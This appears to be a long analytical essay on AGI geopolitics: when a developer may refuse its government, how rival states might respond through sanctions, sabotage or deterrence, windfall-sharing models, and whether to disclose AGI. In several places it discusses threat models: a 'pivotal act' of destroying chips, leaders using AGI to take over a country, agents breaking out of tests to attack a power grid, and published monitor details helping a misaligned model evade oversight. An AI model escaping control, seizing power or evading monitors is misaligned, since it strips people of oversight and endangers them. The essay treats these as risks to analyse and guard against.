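A developer, like any company, may decline to sell to its government. Hardly anyone in the Pentagon dispute denied that Anthropic could turn down a contract. Lin and Thayer agree on that, though they disagree about what the government may do after a refusal. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that other suppliers were available.

Anthropic's refusal was also easier to defend than many would be. Anthropic refused publicly, objected to only two uses, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The demand came from a cabinet secretary's memo, and Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to permit every lawful use. Anthropic was defying one department rather than the whole elected government.

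One of its two reasons is stronger than the other. A developer knows better than its customers how its model fails, so it is well placed to judge that Claude is not ready to control weapons. It has no special authority to judge that surveillance law is out of date, which is a matter for legislators. But a company doesn't have to take part in something just because legislators haven't considered it yet.

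Hegseth's complaint about a veto becomes stronger as a developer gets closer to AGI. In February the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within hours, so Anthropic's refusal did not prevent it from doing anything. If only one developer had AGI, that developer could determine what the government was able to do by refusing. Similarly, a hospital can excuse a surgeon who objects to an operation if another is on duty, but it is much harder to excuse the only surgeon in town. A first mover therefore has less right to refuse than one of several competing suppliers, even if its motives are just as good.

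What the government asks for also matters. A developer that refuses to go faster may delay its country and possibly lose it a lead, and may be wrong to refuse, but refusing an order to stop exposes everyone to a risk that their elected representatives have rejected. The developer can challenge that order in court, but it should stop while the judges decide. The saviour premium makes this harder to accept, because a developer that believes it is the safest will always think that stopping helps a less safe one. A government has heard that argument from every developer and is better placed to compare the developers.

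Secret resistance is wrong in nearly every case. A developer that quietly weakened a model would leave soldiers relying on a system that might fail them, and would confirm Michael's fear. If Congress passes a law that the developer can't accept and the courts uphold it, its leaders can resign, and its staff can leave with them. They would then be refusing to take part, but also giving up control of AGI.

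The hardest case is an elected government that means to use AGI to make sure it never loses another election. Its authority depends on voters being able to remove it, so a developer would be right not to help. But a developer that wanted to keep its own power could easily persuade itself that it faced such a government. The developer should therefore have to convince people who gain nothing from its refusal, such as judges, opposition legislators and former officials of both parties. If none of them agree, it has probably mistaken a policy it dislikes for an attempt to end democracy.

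## How rival companies and states respond

A foreign government can't sue the developer, question its staff or vote out the officials who supervise it. It sees only new data centres, published models and what its spies learn. From this evidence, a developer that means to share AGI with the world looks much like one that means to rule it, since both buy chips, hire researchers, keep secrets and say that their intentions are good. Rivals therefore have to plan for what the developer could do, and a developer close to AGI may soon have a decisive strategic advantage.

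*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes what that advantage would require militarily. It focuses on superintelligence because ordinary AGI might spread gradually enough for other states to keep up. For one state to dominate, its capability would have to grow too fast for others to match in time. The system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities can resist that enemy's demands. A system that designed better drones but couldn't stop a missile fired from a submarine would probably fall short. But a rival can't wait for proof that both conditions hold, because by then it would be too late to respond.

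### Deploying AGI as an act of aggression

A 2023 forum post, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, argues that outsiders have reason to fear AGI even if its developer solves alignment. The argument has three premises:

1. Building AGI carries a real risk of killing everyone, including people who never agreed to take that risk.
2. An aligned AGI gives one set of values an immense boost and changes the world in ways that most people did not choose.
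3. Some people and states, possibly including states with nuclear weapons, would fight to prevent this.

According to the post, much of the world could see deployment as an attack, and someone might bomb the data centres even if the AGI were perfectly aligned.

The post supports the first premise with an analogy. If a stranger drugged a short-sighted person in an alley and performed laser surgery on their eyes, the patient would have a serious complaint even if the operation went well. For the second premise, the post lists possible creators of an aligned AGI: an authoritarian state, a company that cares mainly about profit, an ideologue, a well-meaning person with blind spots, and a well-meaning person who somehow finds rules that suit nearly everyone. Only the last is clearly good for a rival, and a developer with blind spots will believe it is the last kind.

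The third premise rests on a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth files past a developer who is about to deploy AGI. Each person hears what will happen and may shoot the developer without punishment. The post's author guesses that the developer would be dead before the hundredth person. But even if only one person in a million wanted to shoot, that would be about 8,000 people. The test therefore requires near unanimity, and hardly any major change in history would have passed it.

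The premise requires much less than that, because a single well-armed state could attack alone. Suppose five nuclear powers felt threatened and each had an independent 5% chance of attacking. The chance that at least one would attack is 23%. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to stopping AGI by force as well as to deploying it.

### The objection that change will be gradual

One commenter on the post replied that the basic argument would also have counted against industrialisation. Even if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and people would buy that instead. Other commenters expected many competing systems with different values, which people would adopt by choice, as they did with cars. In that world, a rival state would have its own AGI before anyone could use AGI to dominate it.

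The post's author conceded that even enemies rarely launch deadly attacks just because one of them is pulling ahead economically, and said the argument was mainly about a sudden leap. The author still thought that AGI would differ from earlier inventions in an important way, because an army of aligned AGI systems would not mutiny and its leaders would not have to earn its trust, as the leaders of a human army must.

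The strength of the aggression argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The small gaps between developers in late 2026 support the commenters, but recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a long one.

Slow change can also frighten states. Many historians think German leaders were more willing to risk war in 1914 because they expected Russia to be too strong for them a few years later. A state that expects to fall steadily further behind in AI could reason the same way.

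### What a rival state can do

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy AGI within two years. It can accept this, try to coerce the rival, or negotiate.

States have sometimes accepted a loss of relative power without going to war. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a major war. Most small countries will have no realistic alternative to acceptance. Great powers, however, have often fought. The political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and counted 12 wars, though critics dispute his choice of cases.

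Coercion usually starts with sanctions. The United States is well placed to impose them because its companies run much of the world's cloud computing and its currency dominates international finance. China has fewer options but still has some leverage. Wu (2026) recalls in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic components.

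If sanctions fail, a state can turn to covert operations. It could steal the model and deploy it first, sabotage the data centre or its power supply, or leak documents that turn the developer's own public against the project. The last resort is a military strike. These measures tend to delay a determined rival rather than stop it. Around 2010, for example, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. The United States and Israel spent years on sanctions and sabotage against Iran, and by 2026 they were at war with it.

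An agreement made before deployment would need at least two clauses. The first would bar each side from deploying AGI until both accepted the evidence that it was aligned. This should be the easier clause to negotiate, because no government wants a system that nobody can control. The second would settle what the AGI may be used for. Few states would object to medical research or cleaner energy, but research in fundamental physics might lead to new weapons. Even preventing catastrophes could be controversial, because it might involve watching laboratories in other countries.

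Each side would also have to check that the other was keeping its word. They could count chips, inspect data centres and interview scientists. Nuclear weapons often have locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code, and a similar lock on large data centres could require both states to approve a training run before it began.

Negotiation is the least dangerous of the three responses if there is time for it. The first US–Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, longer than the warning in this example. A developer that wants an agreement to be possible therefore needs talks to begin well before it is sure it will succeed in building AGI.

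### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists hope the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state which tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would gain much by racing to complete such a project, since none could expect to finish it undisturbed.

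The comparison between sabotaging AI projects and nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness, even though large data centres are easier to attack than submarines. A state can wait to retaliate until nuclear missiles are on their way, when there is little doubt about what has happened. Sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, so it depends on a forecast. A state that acts too early has attacked another country over ordinary commercial activity, but if it waits too long, it can no longer stop the project.

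A developer's good intentions would not protect it from attack by its rivals, because their aim would be to remove a capability that is the same whoever holds it.

### Whether rivals could detect the threshold in time

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a superintelligence project, since foreign intelligence services could track its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers. They are probably right that the project's existence would be hard to hide, but their argument is less convincing about how close the project is to success, because AI that does its own research could make a model much more capable without a new data centre. METR, working inside Anthropic, could not determine how much AI was speeding up research there, and spies would probably have worse access.

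False alarms are a large problem even for a good intelligence service. Suppose that in any three-month period there is a 5% chance that a developer is about to cross the threshold. The service detects a real crossing 80% of the time, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the periods when no crossing is about to happen. Only about 30% of its alarms will be correct. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a developer that was not about to cross the threshold, but a state that waited for near-certainty could easily miss a real crossing.

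More openness would reduce these errors, but Tan finds that it can also create a new danger. Early on, reliable monitoring lets a leader see that its rival is far behind and spend more time on safety. Near the end, the rival can see from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan calls this "breakout" instability. He proposes combining monitoring with a guarantee that the loser will still get something.

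### How a national race undermines its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States should not race for superintelligence. They accept for the sake of argument what supporters of a race usually assume, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that other states know this. If China and Russia believe that an American project will leave them defenceless, they have a strong reason to attack it before it succeeds.

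They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and all of them undermine the case for racing:

- The rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then they would not be racing to build it either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, which would be very difficult on the necessary scale.
- The rivals might think that they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

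Espionage creates a similar trap. If rivals can steal the research, the lead disappears, but if security is good enough to stop them, they may decide that force is their only option. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Winning the race to AGI would also be dangerous. A system able to overpower a rival superpower could overpower the country that built it, if people lost control of it or a few leaders used it against their fellow citizens.

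This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to bring total dominance. It is weaker against someone who expects a smaller advantage and wants their country to have it, because a smaller advantage would give rivals less to fear. Attacking American data centres would also risk nuclear war, and a government that was unsure about superintelligence might well consider war the greater risk.

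Katzke and Futerman still think a race is avoidable, and their own example helps show how. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. But if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, holding back becomes the safer choice for the United States, even if it cares only about itself.

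They call this situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each therefore wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. The threshold is this low only because mutual restraint is worth so much. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to see more than a 50% chance that the other will hold back.

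### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

A developer can try to calm its rivals by promising to give way to them. For example, OpenAI pledges in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned project that will probably reach AGI within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing probably has no practical force today. Anthropic is arguably near AGI as the Charter defines it, yet OpenAI still competes with it. OpenAI could reply that it is just as close to AGI, so no rival is going to get there first. On that reading, the promise applies only once OpenAI is clearly losing, when it would give up the least by stopping.

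OpenAI also decides for itself which projects count as value-aligned. The Charter is a statement of policy, so a rival would have little chance of enforcing it in court. And an agreement by one leading developer to stop competing with another could violate antitrust law.

A more useful promise would name an outside party to judge when the trigger has been met. METR is well placed for this because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could tell both companies which of them was ahead, and by roughly how much, without revealing how either had built its models. Even then, a promise between American companies would not reassure the Chinese government.

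### Sharing the prize

The first mover could instead commit, before anyone has AGI, to share with the losers the enormous profits AGI might bring. Tan treats this commitment, called a windfall clause, as a treaty and uses his model of preemption to calculate how large the share would have to be.

The table uses the earlier example, with I at 10, D at 1,000 and a 90% chance of alignment for both players. It shows how valuable AGI must be for a player to prefer leading to following, and how valuable it must be for leading to have a positive expected payoff. The "suicide region" lies between these two values.

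| Follower's share | Leading beats following above | Leading has a positive payoff above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 122 |
| 25% | 22 | 163 |
| 40% | 56 | 204 |
| 47.6% | 233 | 233 |

A larger share makes both players less eager to go first. If AGI is worth 100, for instance, the motive to preempt disappears once the follower gets more than about 44% of the prize. But a moderate share also makes the suicide region wider, because the leader keeps less and needs a more valuable AGI to break even. Tan's formula for the share that closes the region completely is:

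S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In this example, that comes to 100/210, or 47.6%. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the share would have to be 48.8%. The more dangerous AGI is, the closer the players must come to an equal split.

No company or country is likely to promise half of everything, and keeping the promise would be harder still. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share, and nobody could force it to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if the parties make them beforehand, while they still need each other. Besides money, a government that feared for its independence would want a share of control, such as its own copy of the model or a vote on how the developer uses it.

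And as the earlier example showed, even an equal split leaves the saviour premium untouched.

Tan therefore suggests combining a windfall clause with collateral. The first mover would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian and lose the money if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate from outside assessors. In a winner-takes-all race, the sum would have to be twice the cost of a catastrophe to make a developer as cautious as society would want, and nobody could pay that. A smaller sum would still help, and a developer that offered one voluntarily would give its rivals better evidence of its intentions than it could by publishing an essay.

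### Using the advantage to stop everyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed nearly the opposite. He argues that the first developer with an aligned AGI would need to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from deploying a misaligned one. His usual example, which he does not offer as an actual plan, is having the AI destroy the world's advanced AI chips.

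One safe AGI does not make the next one safe. As software spreads and hardware gets cheaper, someone careless will eventually be able to build AGI. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody deploys a misaligned AGI, there is a 64% chance that it happens within 20 years. A developer that solves alignment but does nothing to prevent such a deployment may have achieved very little.

But a pivotal act is the clearest example of what the aggression argument describes, because one company would be deciding by force what every country may build. Rivals who learned of the plan would have a very strong reason to strike first. Keeping the plan secret would require the developer to deceive its own government and the evaluators it had invited in. Discovery of the plan would also damage the case for AI safety, because people would suspect that the developer had invented the danger as an excuse for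 taking power.

A pivotal act would also be technically risky, because the developer would be trusting its newest and least tested system with an extremely drastic action. If the system were even slightly misaligned, it could do enormous damage.

A milder version would use AGI only to disable dangerous systems. Rivals would still have to trust that description without being able to check it. It would be better for governments to stop dangerous development. In 2023, Yudkowsky himself called in *Time* magazine for an international agreement to end large training runs, which states would enforce by destroying data centres if necessary. That proposal also risks war, but unlike a pivotal act, which exempts whoever carries it out, it would bind every developer, including the one that thinks it is the safest.

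### How rival laboratories reacted in September 2026

The slowdown that Amodei proposed on September 12 tested how rivals respond to a milder offer from one of the leading developers. Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who lead rival AI companies, backed the proposal within days. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare case of competing labs agreeing on something so important, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate.

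OpenAI then agreed to admit outside evaluators, and it and Anthropic both signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. But in November each released a stronger model. Their support for slowing down may still have been sincere, since each company may have been willing to slow down only if the others did, and the government had refused to let them arrange it.

In a trust dilemma, a public statement is a weak commitment because a company that breaks it loses little besides some credibility. The chief executives could have made a stronger commitment by naming a capability level they would not exceed as long as evaluators confirmed that their rivals had not exceeded it either. Each company could announce such a condition on its own, though lawyers might still worry if several did so together.

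### China's reply and the incident channel

China reacted to the same essay with understandable anger. Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres.

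On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to work together. The day before, Trump had played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports both remarks, along with an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* that dismissed the essay.

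From Beijing's point of view, the proposal would have slowed everyone down while keeping China in second place. In Tan's terms, the follower's share would have been close to zero. There may be good reasons to restrict chip sales to an authoritarian state, but a developer can't expect that state to see the restrictions as part of a neutral safety plan. And China's leaders could tell from Trump's remark that he, too, saw AI as a winner-take-all contest.

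Chinese officials still voiced support for AI safety. Castillo and Chan note that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. During his visit to Washington later that month, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

That visit led to the incident hotline. Economic officials from the two countries had already met in New York to discuss early warnings about AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On September 25 the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation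 On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. The main difference between them is that the Chinese one uses the term "AI" where the American one uses "Super Intelligence".

Wu reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The leaders finished their talks without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By mid-November the dialogue had not yet taken place. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

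The channel could still prevent a war that nobody wanted. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that this was an accident and share what it knew about stopping them. The company would first have to notice the problem and tell its government at once. The channel would do much less to ease the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, because a model could cross the threshold during a routine training run, with no incident to report.

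## Whether to disclose, and to whom

If a model crosses a dangerous threshold during a routine training run, outsiders will probably hear of it only if the developer tells them. The developer has many options between secrecy and openness, though people often treat the choice as binary. It could announce that it has AGI and still guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. It could also show its safety case to an evaluator but not to rivals.

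It's more useful to ask what the developer should disclose, and to whom.

| What the developer reveals | What others can do with it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Prepare, ask questions, object | Rivals hurry, or a government takes over |
| What it can do | Judge how urgent the risks are | Rivals learn which goals are achievable |
| The safety case | Look for mistakes in it | Attackers learn where the safeguards are weak |
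| The methods | Make other systems safer, or more capable | Rivals catch up |
| The weights | Study the model, or run it without safeguards | Misuse that nobody can undo |

A developer can use a contract to keep evaluators from sharing what they learn, and officials can classify what it tells them. But the developer can't inform the public without also informing rivals and foreign governments.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

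Kokotajlo argues in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project that a developer that trains AGI in secret endangers everyone, even if it means well. He expects the developer's leaders to hide AGI for longer than the three to nine months he considers usual for a new capability, while they use it to build better systems. He expects them to fear a public backlash and faster competitors, and says they may also privately fear being shut down.

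AGI would make such a secret easier to keep, because a project in which AI did most of the research would have fewer employees who could expose it or object. Google's staff exposed and protested against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Kokotajlo makes an exception for AGI that has to learn from millions of conversations with customers, which its developer could hardly hide.

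Kokotajlo's first worry about secrecy is that too few people would check the system. A few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether it was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of the checkers' concerns to act on. He compares this with SpaceX, whose Starship rockets blew up in test flights even though its engineers had well-tested laws of physics and detailed simulations. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will end up with, and they can't reliably measure those goals afterwards.

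Kokotajlo also worries about how much power a few people would hold. He expects even selfish leaders to tell the President, because a President who knows nothing might listen to a whistleblower and close the project, whereas one who already supports it will see the whistleblower as a traitor. The same few people would then decide whether the AGI should obey the company or the government when the two disagree, and whether it should ever lie for a good cause. They could also have it help them take over the country.

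Informing the White House is therefore no substitute for informing the public. Embedded evaluators add only a few people to the group that knows, and they can't publish everything they find.

### Why he changed his mind, and what he proposes

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was harmful. He expected it to start an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, that rivals are going about as fast as they can, and that China's government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He also came to believe that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

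He had also been thinking of openness as a single scale, with published weights at one end and total secrecy at the other. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, scientists can study them and criticise the safety case, and terrorists can't get the weights. He suggests several ways of achieving this, though he is less sure of them than of the argument behind them:

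- Chief executives promise publicly not to train AGI in secret.
- Once a developer's models reach agreed benchmark scores, it publishes its best internal results on every capability of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to all the models that the company still uses internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date, and lets employees criticise it online without prior approval.

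Kokotajlo estimates that such measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. The same small group would still make the decisions, but a wider range of people could challenge its reasoning first. He wants companies to commit to the measures voluntarily and governments to require them.

Letting employees speak costs the least, since it requires no new technology and doesn't give away a model. Company leaders may still find it hard to accept, because an informed employee's doubts could delay a release or lower the share price. Giving 10,000 researchers access is the most expensive proposal and carries most of the risk.

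### What the Manhattan Project shows

Kokotajlo says that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide from the Soviet Union. Historians broadly support both claims. Alex Wellerstein writes in *Restricted Data* (2021), his history of nuclear secrecy, that the project's leaders saw curious legislators as a threat. The War Department at first hid the spending in general budget lines. By 1944 the sums were too large for that, so officials confided in a handful of congressional leaders, who got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. Harry Truman had asked about the project as a senator, agreed to stop, and learned the details only after he became President in April 1945.

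Meanwhile the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies were sending Moscow details of the bomb's design, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than most of Congress did. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or two.

But Holloway also found evidence that weakens the analogy as an argument for openness. Soviet leaders had heard about the American bomb from their spies for years, but Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, distrusted the reports, and the Soviet project stayed small until the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks later Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash programme. A government that has secret reports about a rival's AGI might doubt them too, and a public announcement could settle the debate in favour of those who want to spend more.

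Secrets also sometimes hold. Germany never realised during the war that Britain was reading its Enigma messages, although thousands of people worked on them at Bletchley Park. But the Manhattan Project shows that a rival may still find out. A developer can't count on secrecy, but it also shouldn't assume that its rivals already know what it would announce.

### What disclosure could cost

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay questioned him about what rival companies would gain from disclosure. American companies probably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so they may have more to learn from a disclosure than China does. One commenter thought that published scores, model access and talkative employees would together reveal a great deal. Rivals could see which line of research was working, use that evidence to raise money, and train their own models on the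 leading model's answers (distillation).

Another commenter replied that people in the industry and their investors basically already know what is happening. The wider public doesn't, and without a credible source it can dismiss the reports as hype. If that's right, secrecy hides the truth mainly from people who aren't racing. The commenter also asked whether companies with a longer lead would actually spend more on safety. A developer that says it needs secrecy to protect its lead should be able to show how it uses the extra time.

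Misuse is a more serious objection to giving 10,000 people access. A developer could monitor their use and have people review, say, one transcript in a thousand. That works less well for the versions that safety researchers most need, which haven't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A researcher testing such a model makes the same requests an attacker would, so a reviewer may not be able to tell them apart. A smaller group of vetted researchers would find fewer problems but would be much easier to supervise.

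Announcing AGI would also tell thieves where to look. A capable foreign state is probably watching every leading developer already, so this matters more for criminals who don't know which company to attack. A developer that can't yet defend its weights should delay the announcement until it can, but it could tell its government in the meantime, since it may need help with security.

Panic is harder to predict. People might empty their bank accounts or demand a badly designed law. But secrecy can also alarm people, because rumours spread when reliable information is missing. In late 2026 a false rumour spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. A short, accurate statement with some practical advice would probably have caused less alarm.

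A developer may also keep quiet because it fears that the government will take over the project. That danger is real, for reasons discussed earlier, but it doesn't justify secrecy towards an elected government well, because a company that hides AGI so that nobody can regulate it is making a decision that voters and their representatives were supposed to make.

### A model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous

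*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the case against disclosure as a mathematical model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

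A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The other important quantity is µ. If µ is low, the teams have similar capabilities, and one can easily overtake the others by dropping its precautions.

With two teams, the level of safety depends on what they know:

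- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(2e).
- If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e).
- If both know everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the other team.

In all three cases, s cannot exceed 1. The third formula shows most clearly why knowledge can be dangerous. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, choosing a safety level of 0.5 would let the second team overtake it by dropping to just under 0.3. The second team would prefer a 30% chance of success to losing. The leader can avoid being overtaken only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could choose complete safety.

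The table gives the overall chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| µ | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Both teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell whether dropping a precaution would help it win. Developers were close to that position in 2013, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AGI, but they can't return to it now that they constantly measure their own models. They can only choose between the last two columns, where sharing information increases the risk when µ is 2 but reduces it when µ is 1 and enmity is low.

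Enmity affects the risk more than secrecy does in these examples. When µ is 2 and both teams know everything, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%, whereas hiding each team's capability from the other cuts it only to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. A developer that hides its progress might therefore raise the risk as well as lower it.

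### Whether rivals are already racing at full speed

If Kokotajlo is right that rivals are going as fast as they can, the model's warning matters much less. As µ approaches zero, teams take no precautions in any of the three cases, so knowing more can't make them take fewer. But developers in 2026 still have precautions they could drop if they learned that a rival was about to win. OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have let evaluators in.

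States probably have even more room to accelerate. Neither the United States nor China has publicly committed a share of its economy to AGI comparable to the share the Manhattan Project took. An announcement could lead them to do so, as Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb program. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore more convincing about companies than about governments.

However, the model includes only the racers, not the scientists who might find a flaw in the safety case or the legislators who might punish a company for skipping tests. Most of the benefits Kokotajlo expects come from these people. The model can't be used to determine whether those benefits outweigh the danger, but it suggests a way to reduce the danger. Prompt notice that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold would meet most of the public's needs. Exact scores, updated weekly, would be much more useful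 to a rival that wanted to know how close it was, so the developer could show those only to evaluators and officials.

### Different rules for methods, goals and capabilities

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argues that the effects of openness depend on what a developer is open about. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance, since rivals have less reason to cut corners if they expect to gain from the project's success.

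Bostrom is much more worried about disclosing scientific methods and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, the race gets closer, and the leader may lose the chance to pause. He imagines a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a seven-month lead could do that work and stay in front. If its publications had saved the nearest rival two months, its lead would be only five months, and it would have to choose between safety and staying ahead. A developer in a close race faces the same pressure if safety makes its system slower, because accepting the slower system could cause it to fall behind.

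Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but may intensify the race. Bostrom also thinks it could make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see when and where to step in. Publishing the science and code would make nationalisation less likely by spreading AI across more organisations and countries, which would leave less for any one government to seize.

Bostrom gives a good reason to let outsiders examine safety in particular. Developers get clear feedback on capability, since a model either solves a problem or fails, but they can fool themselves about safety for much longer. Outside critics should therefore improve safety work more than they speed up capability. He adds, as an exception, that a group much more altruistic than everyone else might lose some of its focus on safety by letting others in. Well-meaning developers will find this exception flattering,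 and nearly every developer could claim it, so it shouldn't count for much without outside evidence.

A developer might plan to publish freely now and stop when AGI gets close. Bostrom points out that this would bring the early benefits of openness with fewer downsides, but would give up one of its main attractions. A promise to share AGI won't reassure people if the developer can withdraw it just before there is anything to share.

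The forum post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* applies the idea to governments, proposing that states publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, and keep their capabilities private. If the United States published a better way to detect deceptive answers, China's systems would become safer and the American lead would hardly change. The post describes this as giving up a very small amount of lead time for a much larger reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

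However, many safety methods also improve capability. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved, but also more useful and easier to sell. The post acknowledges this and suggests removing the details that improve capability where possible, and otherwise accepting a small loss. That seems reasonable for tests and for tools for inspecting a model's internals. It's less convincing for monitoring systems, because publishing exactly how a monitor works could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Evaluators could check those details in private.

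### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a dangerous discovery in stages. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been in private talks with the Trump administration since the summer. Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. The companies believed they plausibly could break the encryption with enough computing power, but they hadn't done so.

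On November 28, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, noted speculation among outsiders that AI labs were holding back results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. Four days later the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. It told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected the attacks to improve.

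Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He wouldn't identify the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

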